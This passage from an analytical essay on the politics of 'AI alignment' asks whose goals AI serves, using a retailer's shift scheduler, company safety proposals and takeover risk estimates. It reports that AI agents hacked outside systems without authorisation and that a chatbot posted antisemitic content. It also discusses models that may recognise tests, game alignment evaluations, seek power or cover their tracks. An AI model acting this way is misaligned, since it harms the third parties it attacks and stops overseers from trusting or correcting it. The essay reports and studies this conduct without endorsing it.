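Christian's definition doesn't determine whether the scheduler is aligned, because "we" includes both the retailer and Joan, who want different things. Korinek and Balwit also ask how many people in Hubinger's "we" would have to agree before an action counts as bad.

The definitions are often vague, but vagueness alone doesn't hide conflicts of interest. Christiano wrote a precise definition and a loose one in the same year, which looks more like shorthand than strategy. People also use "we" loosely when writing about climate change and public health, and the looseness often benefits no one.

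The vagueness of "alignment" does more harm when the word changes meaning partway through an argument. Suppose a vendor says that aligned AI respects human values, and then that its scheduling software is aligned because it follows the retailer's instructions almost perfectly. Both statements use established meanings of the word, but together they suggest that the software respects the interests of the workers it schedules, which nobody has checked.

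*The message hidden within the pattern*, a philosophical paper on alignment, uses both meanings in its abstract. It first describes the alignment problem as getting superintelligent AI to promote "wider social, personal, and environmental values". It then says that standard formulations treat the problem largely as an engineering matter of keeping machines consistent with the designer's intentions. The two goals coincide only if the designer wants what is good for everybody else.

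Researchers could measure how often the word "aligned" confuses people. They could tell one group that an AI scheduler is "aligned" and another that it "reliably follows the employer's instructions", then ask both groups whether it would protect a worker's hours. If the first group expected more protection, the claim that the word is ambiguous would have direct support, which lists of vague definitions cannot provide.

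Grietzer (2024), in an essay for the AI Objectives Institute, a research organisation, argues that the word hides disagreements among researchers as well. People use "the alignment problem" for at least six problems:

1. stopping AI agents from taking over;
2. making AI's reasoning intelligible to people;
3. making AI good at solving the problems that users or designers give it;
4. making sure AI strengthens people's ability to direct their own lives;
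5. teaching AI agents a "human utility function", a numerical measure of what people value;
6. making sure AI leads to good results for society in the long run.

The retailer's scheduler does very well on the third problem but, for Joan, badly on the fourth. Someone who thinks of alignment as task reliability would call the scheduler a success. Grietzer reports that many mainstream AI researchers think of alignment this way, while people who worry about an AI takeover dismiss work on reliability as "safety-washed" research into AI capabilities.

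Grietzer also criticises the assumption that engineers can first learn to align AI with any goal and leave others to choose the goal. Some goals may suit one training method and not another. A retailer can write "sales per paid hour" as a formula, but "treat the staff fairly" might need a different kind of system. If developers perfect only the methods that suit formulas, they will favour goals that can be written as formulas before anyone has chosen a goal. Grietzer tests no training methods, so this remains a possibility.

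Grietzer accepts that AI must be at least minimally controllable before it can serve a company's profit motive, and warns that people who focus only on present harms can overlook technical risks. Grietzer also does not want to add an "institutional alignment problem" to the list, because designing good institutions is not a matter of getting everyone to pursue one preconceived goal.

### Harms described as errors

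Kasy objects that the term "value alignment" makes a company's choices look like mistakes. Facebook built algorithms to maximise engagement and profit, and they succeeded. If they also spread misinformation or harmed teenagers' mental health, other people suffered most of the consequences. In 2021, a former employee leaked documents showing that the company's own researchers had warned that Instagram, which it also owns, made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies.

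This is good evidence that the harm followed from the company's goals, but weaker evidence that anyone used the idea of alignment to disguise it, because Facebook mostly replied that critics had misread its research. Russell's book *Human Compatible* comes closer to what Kasy has in mind. It uses feeds that maximise clicks to illustrate what happens when people give machines the wrong objective. That description fits a company that regrets the result, but not one that would choose the same objective again.

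The Grok case offers stronger evidence on this point than Facebook's, because Musk did blame a technical fault for the chatbot's antisemitic posts in July 2025. His explanation left out his company xAI's decision, days earlier, to tell Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, an instruction xAI removed after the posts appeared. But xAI probably did not want Grok to praise Hitler, so the posts were partly a real engineering failure.

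How a firm responds to a costly remedy can help distinguish errors from choices. If the scheduler gives Joan eight hours because it has misread her availability, the retailer can correct the record and lose nothing. But replacing system A with system B would cost the retailer $30,000 a year in profit. If the retailer knows this, keeps system A and tells Joan that the software is "still learning", it is presenting a decision as an error.

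Some Marxist critics apply the same argument to AI as a whole. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter in which it called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 and warned of "loss of control of our civilization". These critics reply that most people never had control of AI to lose, because governments write national AI strategies, fund research and restrict chip exports, while companies decide how fast to build. They borrow from the political theorist Langdon Winner, who argued that there are always industrialists behind industrialisation, and say that talk of runaway machines hides the people behind AI. They see the problem as political and argue that better algorithms or ethical codes cannot fix it.

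These critics are right that people choose the pace of AI development. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show that a company can stop training when it decides to. Some of the critics conclude from this that AI is not getting out of control at all, but that does not follow, because a company can decide to build a system without controlling everything it does. OpenAI learned this when its agents attacked Hugging Face without authorisation. Calling that attack purely political would also be inaccurate.

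Couldry avoids this mistake, since he takes the loss of control seriously as well as blaming capitalism for it. In Jacobin, he makes the concealment claim about alignment itself, calling the conflict between profit and a tolerable human life "the deeper misalignment problem that Big Tech can't openly talk about". Much labour scholarship on AI documents conflicts over monitoring, pay and bargaining. The word "alignment" might hide these conflicts, but this scholarship cannot show that it does, because its findings would be just as true if nobody had ever used the word.

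"Can't openly talk about" is too strong, however. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a race to the bottom "spurred by commercial incentives" could make AI's risks more acute. The company also proposed wage insurance, capital accounts and a larger safety net for people whom AI disrupts in June, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). These policies would compensate workers for some of what employers do with AI but give them no say in it. Company leaders seem readier to discuss compensating workers than giving them a say.

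### What companies gain

The best-known case for the function version is *The Artificiality of Alignment*, which the machine-learning researcher Jessica Dai published in The Gradient in 2023. She starts from a newspaper interview in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined alignment as making AI systems pursue "what the people building them are seeking to achieve". This definition does at least specify whose goals the systems should pursue. Dai points out that private companies build the most powerful systems and need products that sell.

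In practice, Dai writes, alignment work relied mainly on preference training, in which raters favoured answers that were helpful, harmless and honest. Dai compares this to the focus groups companies have long used to find out what customers like. It is easier to choose values that make a chatbot generally useful than values that would prevent a catastrophe, and easier to average people's reactions than to deal with their disagreements. Anthropic also advertised the three qualities on its product pages. Dai concludes that alignment work often becomes "product development in disguise".

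Such training may also improve how a model sounds more than it changes what the model has learned. Dai asked ChatGPT and Claude to describe an Asian student, a woman whose name began with M. Both named her Mei, described her as shy, studious and diligent, and had her chafe against her parents' high expectations. Neither used a slur, but both repeated the same stereotype. This is one prompt to two models that are now very old, so it illustrates the worry but doesn't show how common the problem was.

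Dai concedes that most people at OpenAI are probably not there just to get rich, that companies may reasonably build products, and that alignment research may turn out to reduce real harms. But it seems "a bit too coincidental" to Dai that the main research methods are so good for business.

A company that cared only about safety might have developed some of the same methods as one that cared about sales, because a model that does what people ask is easier to sell and also, in some respects, easier to control. The history also counts against the idea that firms adopted the word "alignment" to sell chatbots. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, published a technical agenda on "aligning superintelligence with human interests" in 2014, a year before OpenAI was founded. In an early demonstration of learning from human feedback, in 2017, researchers taught a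 simulated robot to do a backflip.

People can adopt a word for one reason and keep it for another, though. Companies could have called much of this training "quality control", but "alignment" may attract people who would never apply for a job in quality control. Researchers could test that by advertising the same duties under both names and comparing who applies.

Amodei openly says that Anthropic wants to benefit commercially from safety. The company says it aims to get AI companies to compete on safety, in a "race to the top". If customers reward the safest developer, the trust it gains is the intended result and nobody needs to object. The plan goes wrong if customers, like Joan and probably the retailer, cannot tell a safe model from one whose maker talks well about safety.

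The language has not won the companies much trust in Washington. In October, Curi (2026) reported in *Washington's message to AI execs* that Washington was losing patience with AI's leaders and that they had become a serious political liability. Even some people who share the leaders' fears dislike how they present them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job properly.

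Critics can also use the word "alignment" for their own purposes. *The Gordian Knot of AI Alignment* (2026), an opinion piece in the progressive outlet Common Dreams, calls for global regulation to align AI with what is good for humanity. It leaves "humanity" as vague as companies do, but uses that vagueness to argue for limits on them.

### Companies that ask for rules

On 30 November 2026, the leaders of several AI companies called for limits on their own industry within hours of one another. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) lists among them mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, outside evaluators inside the laboratories, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one. The government would also be able to block training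 or releases. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Laboratories would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold.

David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. Sacks was the White House's AI and crypto "czar" until March 2026 and now co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers. He argues that audits and assessments are fixed costs that a big laboratory with a single family of models can afford but the makers of many small custom models cannot.

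Suppose every model needs a $20 million audit. A company with one model and $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 per cent of that revenue on the audit. A company with 50 custom models that each earn $1 million would owe $1 billion, or 20 times its revenue, and would have to close. The large company would then gain some of the closed company's customers.

The argument works only if the rules cover small models. A law could apply only to developers that spend more than a very large sum on training, so the company with 50 custom models would pay nothing. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially ones that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. Legislators may therefore have to choose between protecting small firms and covering all the models that could do harm.

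Sacks had a different objection in September, after Amodei's first essay. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told the two companies to slow down if they wished. But he opposed waiving antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and he opposed replacing product liability, which lets people sue over harm from a defective product, with an approval process. Rival firms that agree to produce less can usually charge more, so suspicion of such a waiver is reasonable even if the firms are sincere. Sacks also doubts the danger. He told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that the fears were "becoming a panic".

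Writers on the left share the suspicion of the companies but not the doubt about the danger. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei is sincere, but says that all his September proposals would benefit Anthropic, for instance by requiring competitors to adopt testing that Anthropic already does. Karpf also observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. In his newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf applies the field's own term to Amodei, writing that his moral concerns and self-interest "are not, and cannot be, aligned".

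Karpf's most detailed objection concerns the outside evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors matter because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, so an evaluator with the same skills who earns $80,000 will eventually apply for a job there. If the industry's funders match the salary, the evaluators depend on the people they are supposed to check.

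Amodei's November proposals address part of this because they would put the requirements into law, but they do not settle the question of pay. The compulsory wait is harder to explain as self-interest than the audits are, because it would delay Anthropic's own next model. But it would also delay OpenAI's, and a company that is ahead may want everyone to slow down.

The best evidence that a company's safety proposals can bring it favourable rules comes from a plan that OpenAI published in 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviewed the plan later that year. It found that the plan specified "preemption", meaning federal law that overrides the states' own rules, far more fully than the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors on which everything else depended. If Congress enacted only the finished parts, OpenAI would escape state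 regulation before federal regulation could work. The Gradient essay made a similar charge in 2023, when OpenAI was publicly calling for regulation while lobbying to weaken it.

All this evidence concerns talk of safety in general, and little of it depends on the word "alignment". Altman and Brockman warned that something far beyond human understanding might be beyond human control "even if we succeed in building perfectly aligned AI". A company that relied on the word to reassure people would be unlikely to say that perfect alignment might not be enough.

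The political right also asks whose values AI follows. In July 2025, President Trump signed an order against "woke AI" that directed federal agencies to buy only language models that met its standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. "Human values" is not an adequate answer to this question for conservatives who fear that developers are training their own politics into models, or for socialists who fear that developers are training in the interests of capital.

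### Letters, resignations and dismissals

Staff at AI companies have made some of the same demands as their employers, and some that their employers would not welcome. In July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other laboratories signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". In a passage quoted by the blogger Manton Reece (2026), they wrote that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks and strengthen oversight.

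Jacob Coxon, a developer at Anthropic, and David Robinson, a safety official at OpenAI, resigned in September. According to Couldry, they no longer believed that their companies were taking the risk to humanity's survival seriously. Couldry considers their fears well founded and blames the pursuit of profit. Hallas (2026) reports in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks suggested Coxon's departure was "orchestrated".

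Sacks can point to a possible motive, since public alarm could help large companies get rules that suit them, but this is not evidence that anyone planned it. Coxon left because he distrusted the company that was supposed to gain, and he later testified about AI's risks before a committee of New York's city council. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at the time, and a public resignation over safety was unlikely to attract investors.

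These disputes also complicate the claim that the language of alignment attracts talented staff to firms. People who join a company because they believe in its safety mission may work hard for it, but they are also more likely to object when the company falls short of that mission. VandeHei and Allen write that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic now believe their companies cannot safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some want to stop training new ones. Amodei has since confirmed that Anthropic pushed back its release schedule and delayed training its next model by six weeks. Pressure from staff may have contributed to these delays, though its effect is hard to separate from that of management's own fears.

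A company can also dismiss staff who object. In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its team for aligning superhuman AI, over an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner said that he had shared a safety document with outside researchers for comment, and that the company had also held a memo to its board about poor security against him. OpenAI denied that his warnings led to the dismissal. Outsiders would need to see the document and the company's records to judge whether OpenAI was silencing a safety researcher or responding to an ordinary breach of confidence.

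## The reply that technical alignment comes first for any principal

Someone could accept every criticism of the word "alignment" and still think that the critics need alignment research to succeed. A trade union, a health ministry or a staff cooperative that takes over an AI system will want it to do what they ask, just as a company would. The precondition reply turns this thought into a short argument:

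1. An AI system serves a party reliably only if somebody can make it pursue ends that suit that party.
2. Technical alignment is the ability to make an AI system pursue chosen ends.
3. So a public that wants AI to serve it reliably needs technical alignment too.

The word "reliably" is necessary to the argument because AI can also serve people by accident. For example, a bug in an employer's program for finding union organisers helps the organisers only until somebody fixes it, so no union would want to depend on it.

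The public can regulate AI by passing laws and leaving companies to comply, but companies can only comply if they can control their software. In the HireWatch experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro often followed a company policy that called for unlawful interview questions, but mostly complied when reminded of the law. Its ability to follow instructions benefited the employer in the first case and the applicants in the second.

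The reply is sound for a simple scheduler but changes little, because programmers already know how to make one follow its principal's instructions. If a court ordered the retailer to give every assistant at least 20 hours a week, a programmer could probably add the rule in an afternoon. The reply matters most for advanced systems, whose behaviour developers cannot specify or check so easily.

### Christiano's case for separating control from its uses

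Christiano wrote his 2022 post because he worried that people would turn against alignment research as a whole. Companies were using alignment techniques to make chatbots extremely cautious and inoffensive, which he thought could annoy people enough to cause this. He wanted readers to judge the ability to control AI separately from how companies used it.

Christiano wrote that if the research succeeded, developers could decide whether their systems produced sexual content or gave opinions on current politics. Different developers could choose differently, customers could pick the AI they liked, and legislators could restrict it. He had his own views on these choices but did not think it was his job as an alignment researcher to push for them. The one exception he made was that developers should not build or deploy systems with a significant risk of killing everyone. He put the total risk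 of an irreversible catastrophe at around 10 to 20 per cent.

In the discussion below the post, he advised people who dislike some effects of AI to try to block the harmful uses, or AI development altogether. He thought opposing research that makes AI less dangerous was a poor substitute. On this view, Joan should campaign for a law on shift patterns, or against scheduling software, rather than hope the retailer's software stops doing what the retailer wants.

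This is good advice for her, because a scheduler that ignored its instructions might give her more hours but could just as easily lose her wages or book her for two shifts at once. The advice is less obviously good for the organisers the faulty software fails to find, since they benefit until the bug is fixed. They would still be safer with a law against such software, if they could get one.

Christiano is right to separate the ability to make models obedient from its uses, but the separation is harder to maintain inside a company, where the same employer often pays for both. A researcher at OpenAI who makes models more obedient may have no opinion on how anyone should use them, but the improvement goes into OpenAI's products first, and paying operators benefit.

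### Technical success and moral success

Even if AI must be technically aligned before it can serve workers or the public, technical alignment may not be enough. A retailer that can make its scheduling software pursue any target can still choose to maximise sales per paid hour.

Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all jobs, has argued that people should expect this on a much larger scale. He predicts that if researchers learn to make AI pursue its users' goals, people will mostly use it to increase their own consumption. As evidence, he notes that only 3.1 per cent of American household spending in 2019 went on voluntary gifts and charity. He thinks that, to a first approximation, aligned AI would make people much richer, and that people today are already far richer than their ancestors but have not become selfless.

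Barnett also doubts that a benevolent AI would sell. Employers hire people to work for them, and few would hire someone who proposed to work for humanity as a whole. He expects aligned AI systems to be more like servants, who follow their employers' wishes while obeying the law and ordinary moral norms. That would not protect everyone, because law and custom permit a lot of harm. Most people say they dislike animal suffering, for example, but still eat meat. Barnett concludes that the moral value of solving technical alignment is uncertain and could even be negative.

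The spending figure leaves out taxes, which pay for schools, pensions and unemployment benefits. Many people vote for taxes that they would never pay on their own, so how people spend their wages is a poor guide to what they would do with AI through a government.

One reader objected that people who became rich enough would satisfy their selfish wants and spend the rest of their money on moral aims. Barnett replied that it was unclear whether selfish wants can ever be satisfied, since people today do not obviously give away a larger share of their income than their ancestors did. Nobody has evidence of how people would spend wealth on the scale they were discussing.

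Barnett's prediction resembles the payer claim but does not blame capitalists in particular. If everybody had an equally capable AI servant, Joan would use hers for herself, but such selfishness might do little harm even if it were widespread. Barnett says that a rich society in which people spend money on themselves is not obviously worse than one in which they spend it on each other. However, the retailer can afford a scheduler, while Joan has only eight hours' pay. *Alignment is not all you need* describes the same problem for a whole economy, arguing that even if every system did what its owner meant, whoever controlled advanced AI would essentially control the world's productive capacity.

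The phrase "comes first" can also mislead, because work on public oversight can go ahead while technical alignment research is still under way. If technical alignment takes five years and a working system of public oversight takes ten, the oversight is the more urgent of the two. The precondition reply gives the public a reason to want alignment research, but not to put off deciding whom AI should serve.

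### Whether any values can be added later

The philosopher Iason Gabriel, who works at DeepMind, calls a stronger version of the reply the "simple thesis", which holds that researchers can solve the technical problem in a way that lets people load whatever values they like afterwards. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, notes that some supporters also take it to mean the philosophical questions can wait. He doubts the thesis because the method developers use to build a system may affect which values they can put into it.

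His main example is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. This suits moral theories based on maximising something, such as utilitarianism, better than theories that require only that everyone has enough. It is also less suited to theories based on rights, which rule out certain treatment of people however much good it would do overall.

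Suppose the retailer decides that every assistant has a right to 20 hours a week, and a programmer subtracts $50 from the scheduler's score each time somebody gets less. The scheduler will then cut Joan's hours below 20 in any week when doing so is worth more than $50. A large enough gain will outweigh any fixed penalty. The programmer can easily fix this for hours by forbidding the scheduler to produce any rota that breaks the rule. But Gabriel points out that the most promising methods for such constraints require the designer to specify them completely in advance, and that systems tend to respect them only approximately. A rule such as "Treat the staff with respect" is much harder to specify than a number of hours.

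Developers can try to avoid writing principles down. Gabriel discusses systems that imitate a moral expert, systems that infer people's values from large records of their behaviour, and simulations in which the best-behaved agents survive. But somebody still has to choose the expert, decide whose behaviour goes into the records, or judge which agents behave best. For instance, if the retailer trained a scheduler on its store managers' past rotas, the scheduler would learn what the managers thought was fair.

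Gabriel was writing before ChatGPT, and part of his argument is out of date because developers can now write principles in ordinary language, and a chatbot can apply "treat people with respect" to a new situation without a formula. But the concern about maximising rewards is still current. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, writes that developers train AI agents by reinforcement learning "to get as much reward as they can". He thinks this could lead agents to seek power, undermine human control and cover their tracks, and that recent incidents suggest the danger is more than theoretical. A developer can write excellent principles and still train a model in a way that rewards ignoring them.

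"Technical alignment" may not be a single ability, which weakens the reply that it comes first for any principal. A company will pay for methods that make AI follow one operator's instructions. A public body might need methods that make AI weigh many people's claims at once, or respect limits that no instruction can remove. Progress on the first kind of method may do little for the second. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, observe that most technical discussion concerns one person with one agent, and call for serious work on social alignment as well. A later review, *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), similarly objects that treating technical and moral questions separately hides how they affect each other, though it accepts that the separation keeps a research paper to a manageable size.

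Like Grietzer, Gabriel does not test whether methods influence values, writing only that this "seems possible". He also thinks the simple thesis may be a good design goal, because people disagree about values and AI should be compatible with many of them. He argues that developers would have to aim for this compatibility, because they may not get it automatically.

### Who becomes stronger when AI obeys

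Better control might also strengthen whoever already holds the system, making it harder for the public to get what it wants. *The Alignment Trap* argues that the limits of human helpers have always restrained powerful people. Stalin could never be sure that his subordinates were loyal. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, relied on informants who made mistakes or changed sides, and Soviet planners could not process all the information that a command economy needed. AI that obeyed its operator perfectly would remove these limits. Boston University's online form removed a similar limit on a tiny scale by replacing advisers who might have chosen not to report a striker.

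The essay adds that controllable AI is easier to sell, so safety research attracts investment and speeds up the whole field. It suggests that slowing AI development might be wiser than trying to make it safe, and that researchers should consider keeping some safety methods private.

Readers objected that if nobody can control a very capable AI system, the power its owner loses goes to the AI, not to the public. They added that keeping safety methods private might not slow anyone down, since companies have gone on building more powerful systems without knowing how to make them obey. One reader also pointed out that experiments demonstrating dangerous behaviour give a would-be dictator very little, and may make him more hesitant, whereas a method for making AI loyal to its operator would be much more useful to him. Critics of corporate power could therefore support some kinds of safety research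 and oppose others.

In 2022, a commenter put a version of this worry to Christiano. The commenter asked whether, if only a few companies can afford training, it is unreasonable for people to direct some of their concern at the research that gives those companies control. Christiano agreed that there would probably be only a few very large training runs. But he expected developers to compete on price, and saw no strong reason to expect them to become far more powerful than the firms that supply their computers or build products on their models.

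The commenter then asked what would happen if developers formed a cartel, or all trained their models in the same ideology. Christiano answered that cartels are illegal and that high prices attract new competitors. He thought imposing an ideology on customers who did not want it would probably also be illegal, and would make the company an obvious political target.

Events so far support Christiano more than the commenter on prices, since Anthropic has cut its prices and faces open-weight rivals. The commenter's concern about influence looks stronger, because an owner such as Musk can shape what a popular chatbot tells people without charging high prices. Christiano's answer is also less reassuring for Joan than it might seem, because if power does not stay with the developers, some of it goes to the firms that use their models, including her employer.

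### AI that could serve everyone but not a few

The commenter suggested avoiding the problem by working on AI that directly tries to satisfy humanity's values as a whole. Christiano replied that he found it implausible that AI could be used to pursue humanity's values but not those of a subset of humanity.

Korinek and Stiglitz's weighted total of everybody's well-being shows why technical alignment comes first for any principal. An AI system that could maximise this total for a whole country could also maximise it with every weight set to zero except those of the retailer's shareholders. Changing the weights is easy compared with getting the system to pursue the total at all.

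The commenter imagined two exceptions. Moral progress might require a large and varied population whose members have roughly equal power, so that a small group's values would never settle into a form an AI could follow. Or, once AI that served all of humanity existed, using AI for anything else might be politically impossible. The first idea is speculative, and a retailer that wants higher sales has clear goals. The second is more realistic, but the barrier would come from voters and governments, not from the design of the AI.

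Christiano's claim, though, is about what the technology makes possible, not what a particular business can buy. A developer can train a model to have limits that most operators cannot remove. These limits protect people until the developer drops them or the operator switches to an open-weight model and trains its limits away.

If Christiano is right, engineering alone cannot guarantee that AI will serve the public, and whether it does depends on who controls it. Kasy would agree. Christiano was also wary of letting engineers write everyone's values into an AI system. He preferred to have AI act for people or institutions in ways that outsiders can understand. Christiano, the main defender of the precondition reply, and its critics therefore disagree less about who should choose AI's goals than about how far AI still is from being able to carry them out.

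### When better control helps the public

Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies will build very powerful AI whatever happens, and that there is a 50% chance anybody will be able to control it. If somebody can, there is a 30% chance they will use it to serve the public. Otherwise it will serve their private interests. Now suppose research raises the chance of control to 80%.

| | AI serves the public | AI serves its controller's private interests | Nobody controls AI |
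|---|---|---|---|
| Before the research | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| After it, if power stays as spread out as before | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| After it, if better control also concentrates power | 0.12 | 0.68 | 0.20 |

If the research does not affect who holds power, the probability of public-serving AI rises from 0.15 to 0.24. The probability of privately serving AI rises by more, because private interests controlled most of the controllable AI to begin with. People who mainly want AI to serve the public should welcome this result, though it might displease those whose main aim is to weaken corporations.

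The bottom row shows the case where better control makes its holders so strong that outsiders lose much of their leverage. The chance that a controller serves the public then drops from 0.3 to 0.15, and the chance of public-serving AI falls to 0.12, compared with 0.15 before the research. The research makes public-serving AI less likely whenever the chance that a controller serves the public falls below 0.1875, because 0.8 × 0.1875 = 0.15.

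Even then, the research might be worth having, because it also makes uncontrolled AI much less likely. The answer depends on how bad privately serving AI would be. Give public-serving AI a value of 1, uncontrolled AI a value of 0 and privately serving AI a value of v. Before the research, the expected value is

0.15 + 0.35v,

and afterwards, if power becomes concentrated, it is

0.12 + 0.68v.

The research raises the expected value whenever v is more than 1/11, or about 0.09. Someone who expects private control to resemble today's economy with richer owners might set v at 0.5. They should then want the research, since it raises the expected value from 0.325 to 0.46. Someone who expects private control to mean a permanent dictatorship might set v at zero or below, and should not want it.

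A negative v means that it would be better for nobody to control AI than for a private interest to. If v is below about −0.43, the research does harm even when it leaves the distribution of power unchanged. Christiano had little sympathy for this position and said that people who hold it should argue for it directly. By uncontrolled AI he also means something much worse than a scheduler with a bug. He writes in his 2026 statement that most people could die if humanity permanently lost control of a superintelligent system.

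A dispute about alignment research can depend on either of two questions. One is factual and concerns the extent to which better control of AI would concentrate power. The other is how to compare AI that serves a few people with AI that serves nobody, which no experiment can settle.

### Refusing to build it

The table leaves out the possibility that nobody builds such AI. A public that bans a technology does not need to know how to control it, so the precondition reply does not apply to people who want to be protected from AI rather than served by it. A law against setting shifts by software would protect Joan from the scheduler without any alignment research, although it would not stop a store manager from drawing up the same rota by hand.

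Suppose the public values a world without very powerful AI at 0.5, and also sets v at 0.5. A ban is then better than building AI before the research is done (0.325) or building it afterwards if power becomes concentrated (0.46), but slightly worse than building it afterwards if power does not become concentrated (0.52). With these numbers, the best policy might be to wait until both the research and the rules about power are ready.

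A ban, however, works only if it is obeyed, and it rules out any benefits that only AI could provide. Banning a use, such as the automatic dismissal of workers, may also be easier than stopping every developer in the world from training a powerful model.

None of this conflicts with Christiano's position, since he named opposing AI development as something critics could do. By November 2026, he was asking for part of it himself. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms for now. He argues that their security is too weak to prevent theft, so if a company later slowed down for safety, an adversary could use its stolen methods to get ahead. He thought the security work would take months, possibly six to twelve, and admitted that few people share his view.

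### What developers cannot yet rule out

The 0.5 chance of control in the example was invented, and nobody knows the real figure. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how a developer argues that its own models are safe enough. It claims that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, and that the misalignment Anthropic knows about is unlikely to do much harm. It also argues that Anthropic would very probably have noticed severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour, partly because of experience with earlier models, and that safeguards would probably limit much of the remaining danger. The report lists ways it could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes and that their abilities may change suddenly as they grow.

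METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards had made them safe. They found the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. If a model is safe because it lacks ability, a more capable successor may not be safe.

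The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed passages from it, but did neither. METR later had far more access to company data when it examined a different section. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

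More tests would not automatically resolve the doubt. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made a model better behaved or just better at the tests. An employer has the same difficulty with an employee who behaves well whenever the manager is present, but the employee, unlike the model, has not practised on thousands of simulated tests.

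Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, posting as evhub (2025), wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that he considered most current language models "pretty well aligned" but was very worried about later ones. Paul Christiano is more pessimistic. According to Patel (2026), in the interview *Paul Christiano*, he thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and that the hope is that AI systems will find the solution themselves as they rapidly improve.

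Christiano's estimates show how uncertain such judgements are. In September 2026, he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over three years. He described these figures as subjective beliefs, not the output of a model. In November, speaking as a private citizen and not as a director of the OpenAI Foundation, he told Patel that the risk of an AI takeover within a year was closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent.

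Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic show more directly that developers do not always get what they want. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and Anthropic has had incidents too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, quotes the campaigner Nathan Calvin, who says that Claude hacked outsiders and that Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the cause was "misconfiguration" rather than misaligned goals. According to Calvin, Anthropic later retreated from that letter, and Amodei has conceded that the company could have handled the matter better. Whichever explanation is right, Anthropic did not want Claude to attack outsiders.

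### What this means for the payer claim

Anthropic can examine Claude more closely than anyone else, but it cannot confidently rule out that Claude is misaligned with Anthropic itself. A retailer that rents the model knows less about it. The claim that AI serves whoever pays for it therefore needs a qualification, because it may be that nobody fully controls the most capable systems.

But disobeying its owner does not in itself make an AI system serve anyone else. If Claude deceived Anthropic about its own behaviour, Joan would get no extra hours. The payer claim compares the parties to a conflict, and METR's reviews contain no evidence that AI favours workers over employers when it goes wrong.

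The two sides also worry about different failures. Suppose a scheduler built on such a model draws up 10,000 rotas, follows the retailer's instructions in 9,999 of them and does something bizarre in the last. Researchers who worry about catastrophe study the bizarre one, because a single failure by a much more powerful system could be irreversible, while Joan's income depends almost entirely on the 9,999 that follow the retailer's instructions.

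Companies will also fix some failures sooner than others. A scheduler that leaves the shop empty on a busy Saturday costs the retailer money, so the retailer will complain and the vendor will fix it. When the scheduler works as intended and Joan gets eight hours, no paying customer has reason to complain. Better technical alignment would remove the first kind of failure but leave Joan's rota unchanged. Unless somebody else gains a say in choosing the target, the payer claim will therefore become more accurate as the research succeeds.

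## Proposals to give workers and the public control

A scheduler that works perfectly will give Joan more hours only if somebody changes its target. A law or tax could make her short weeks expensive for the retailer, she and her colleagues could bargain for a different target, or someone other than the retailer could choose it. Governments, unions and researchers have tried versions of all three, with uneven results.

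### Making harm expensive

The retailer would give up system A if it had to pay for the harm, but courts award compensation only for losses that the law recognises. The European Union's revised product liability law, which member states must adopt by 9 December 2026, makes software companies liable for defects that injure people, damage property or destroy data. It does not cover lost wages, and a scheduler that does what the retailer asked is unlikely to count as defective.

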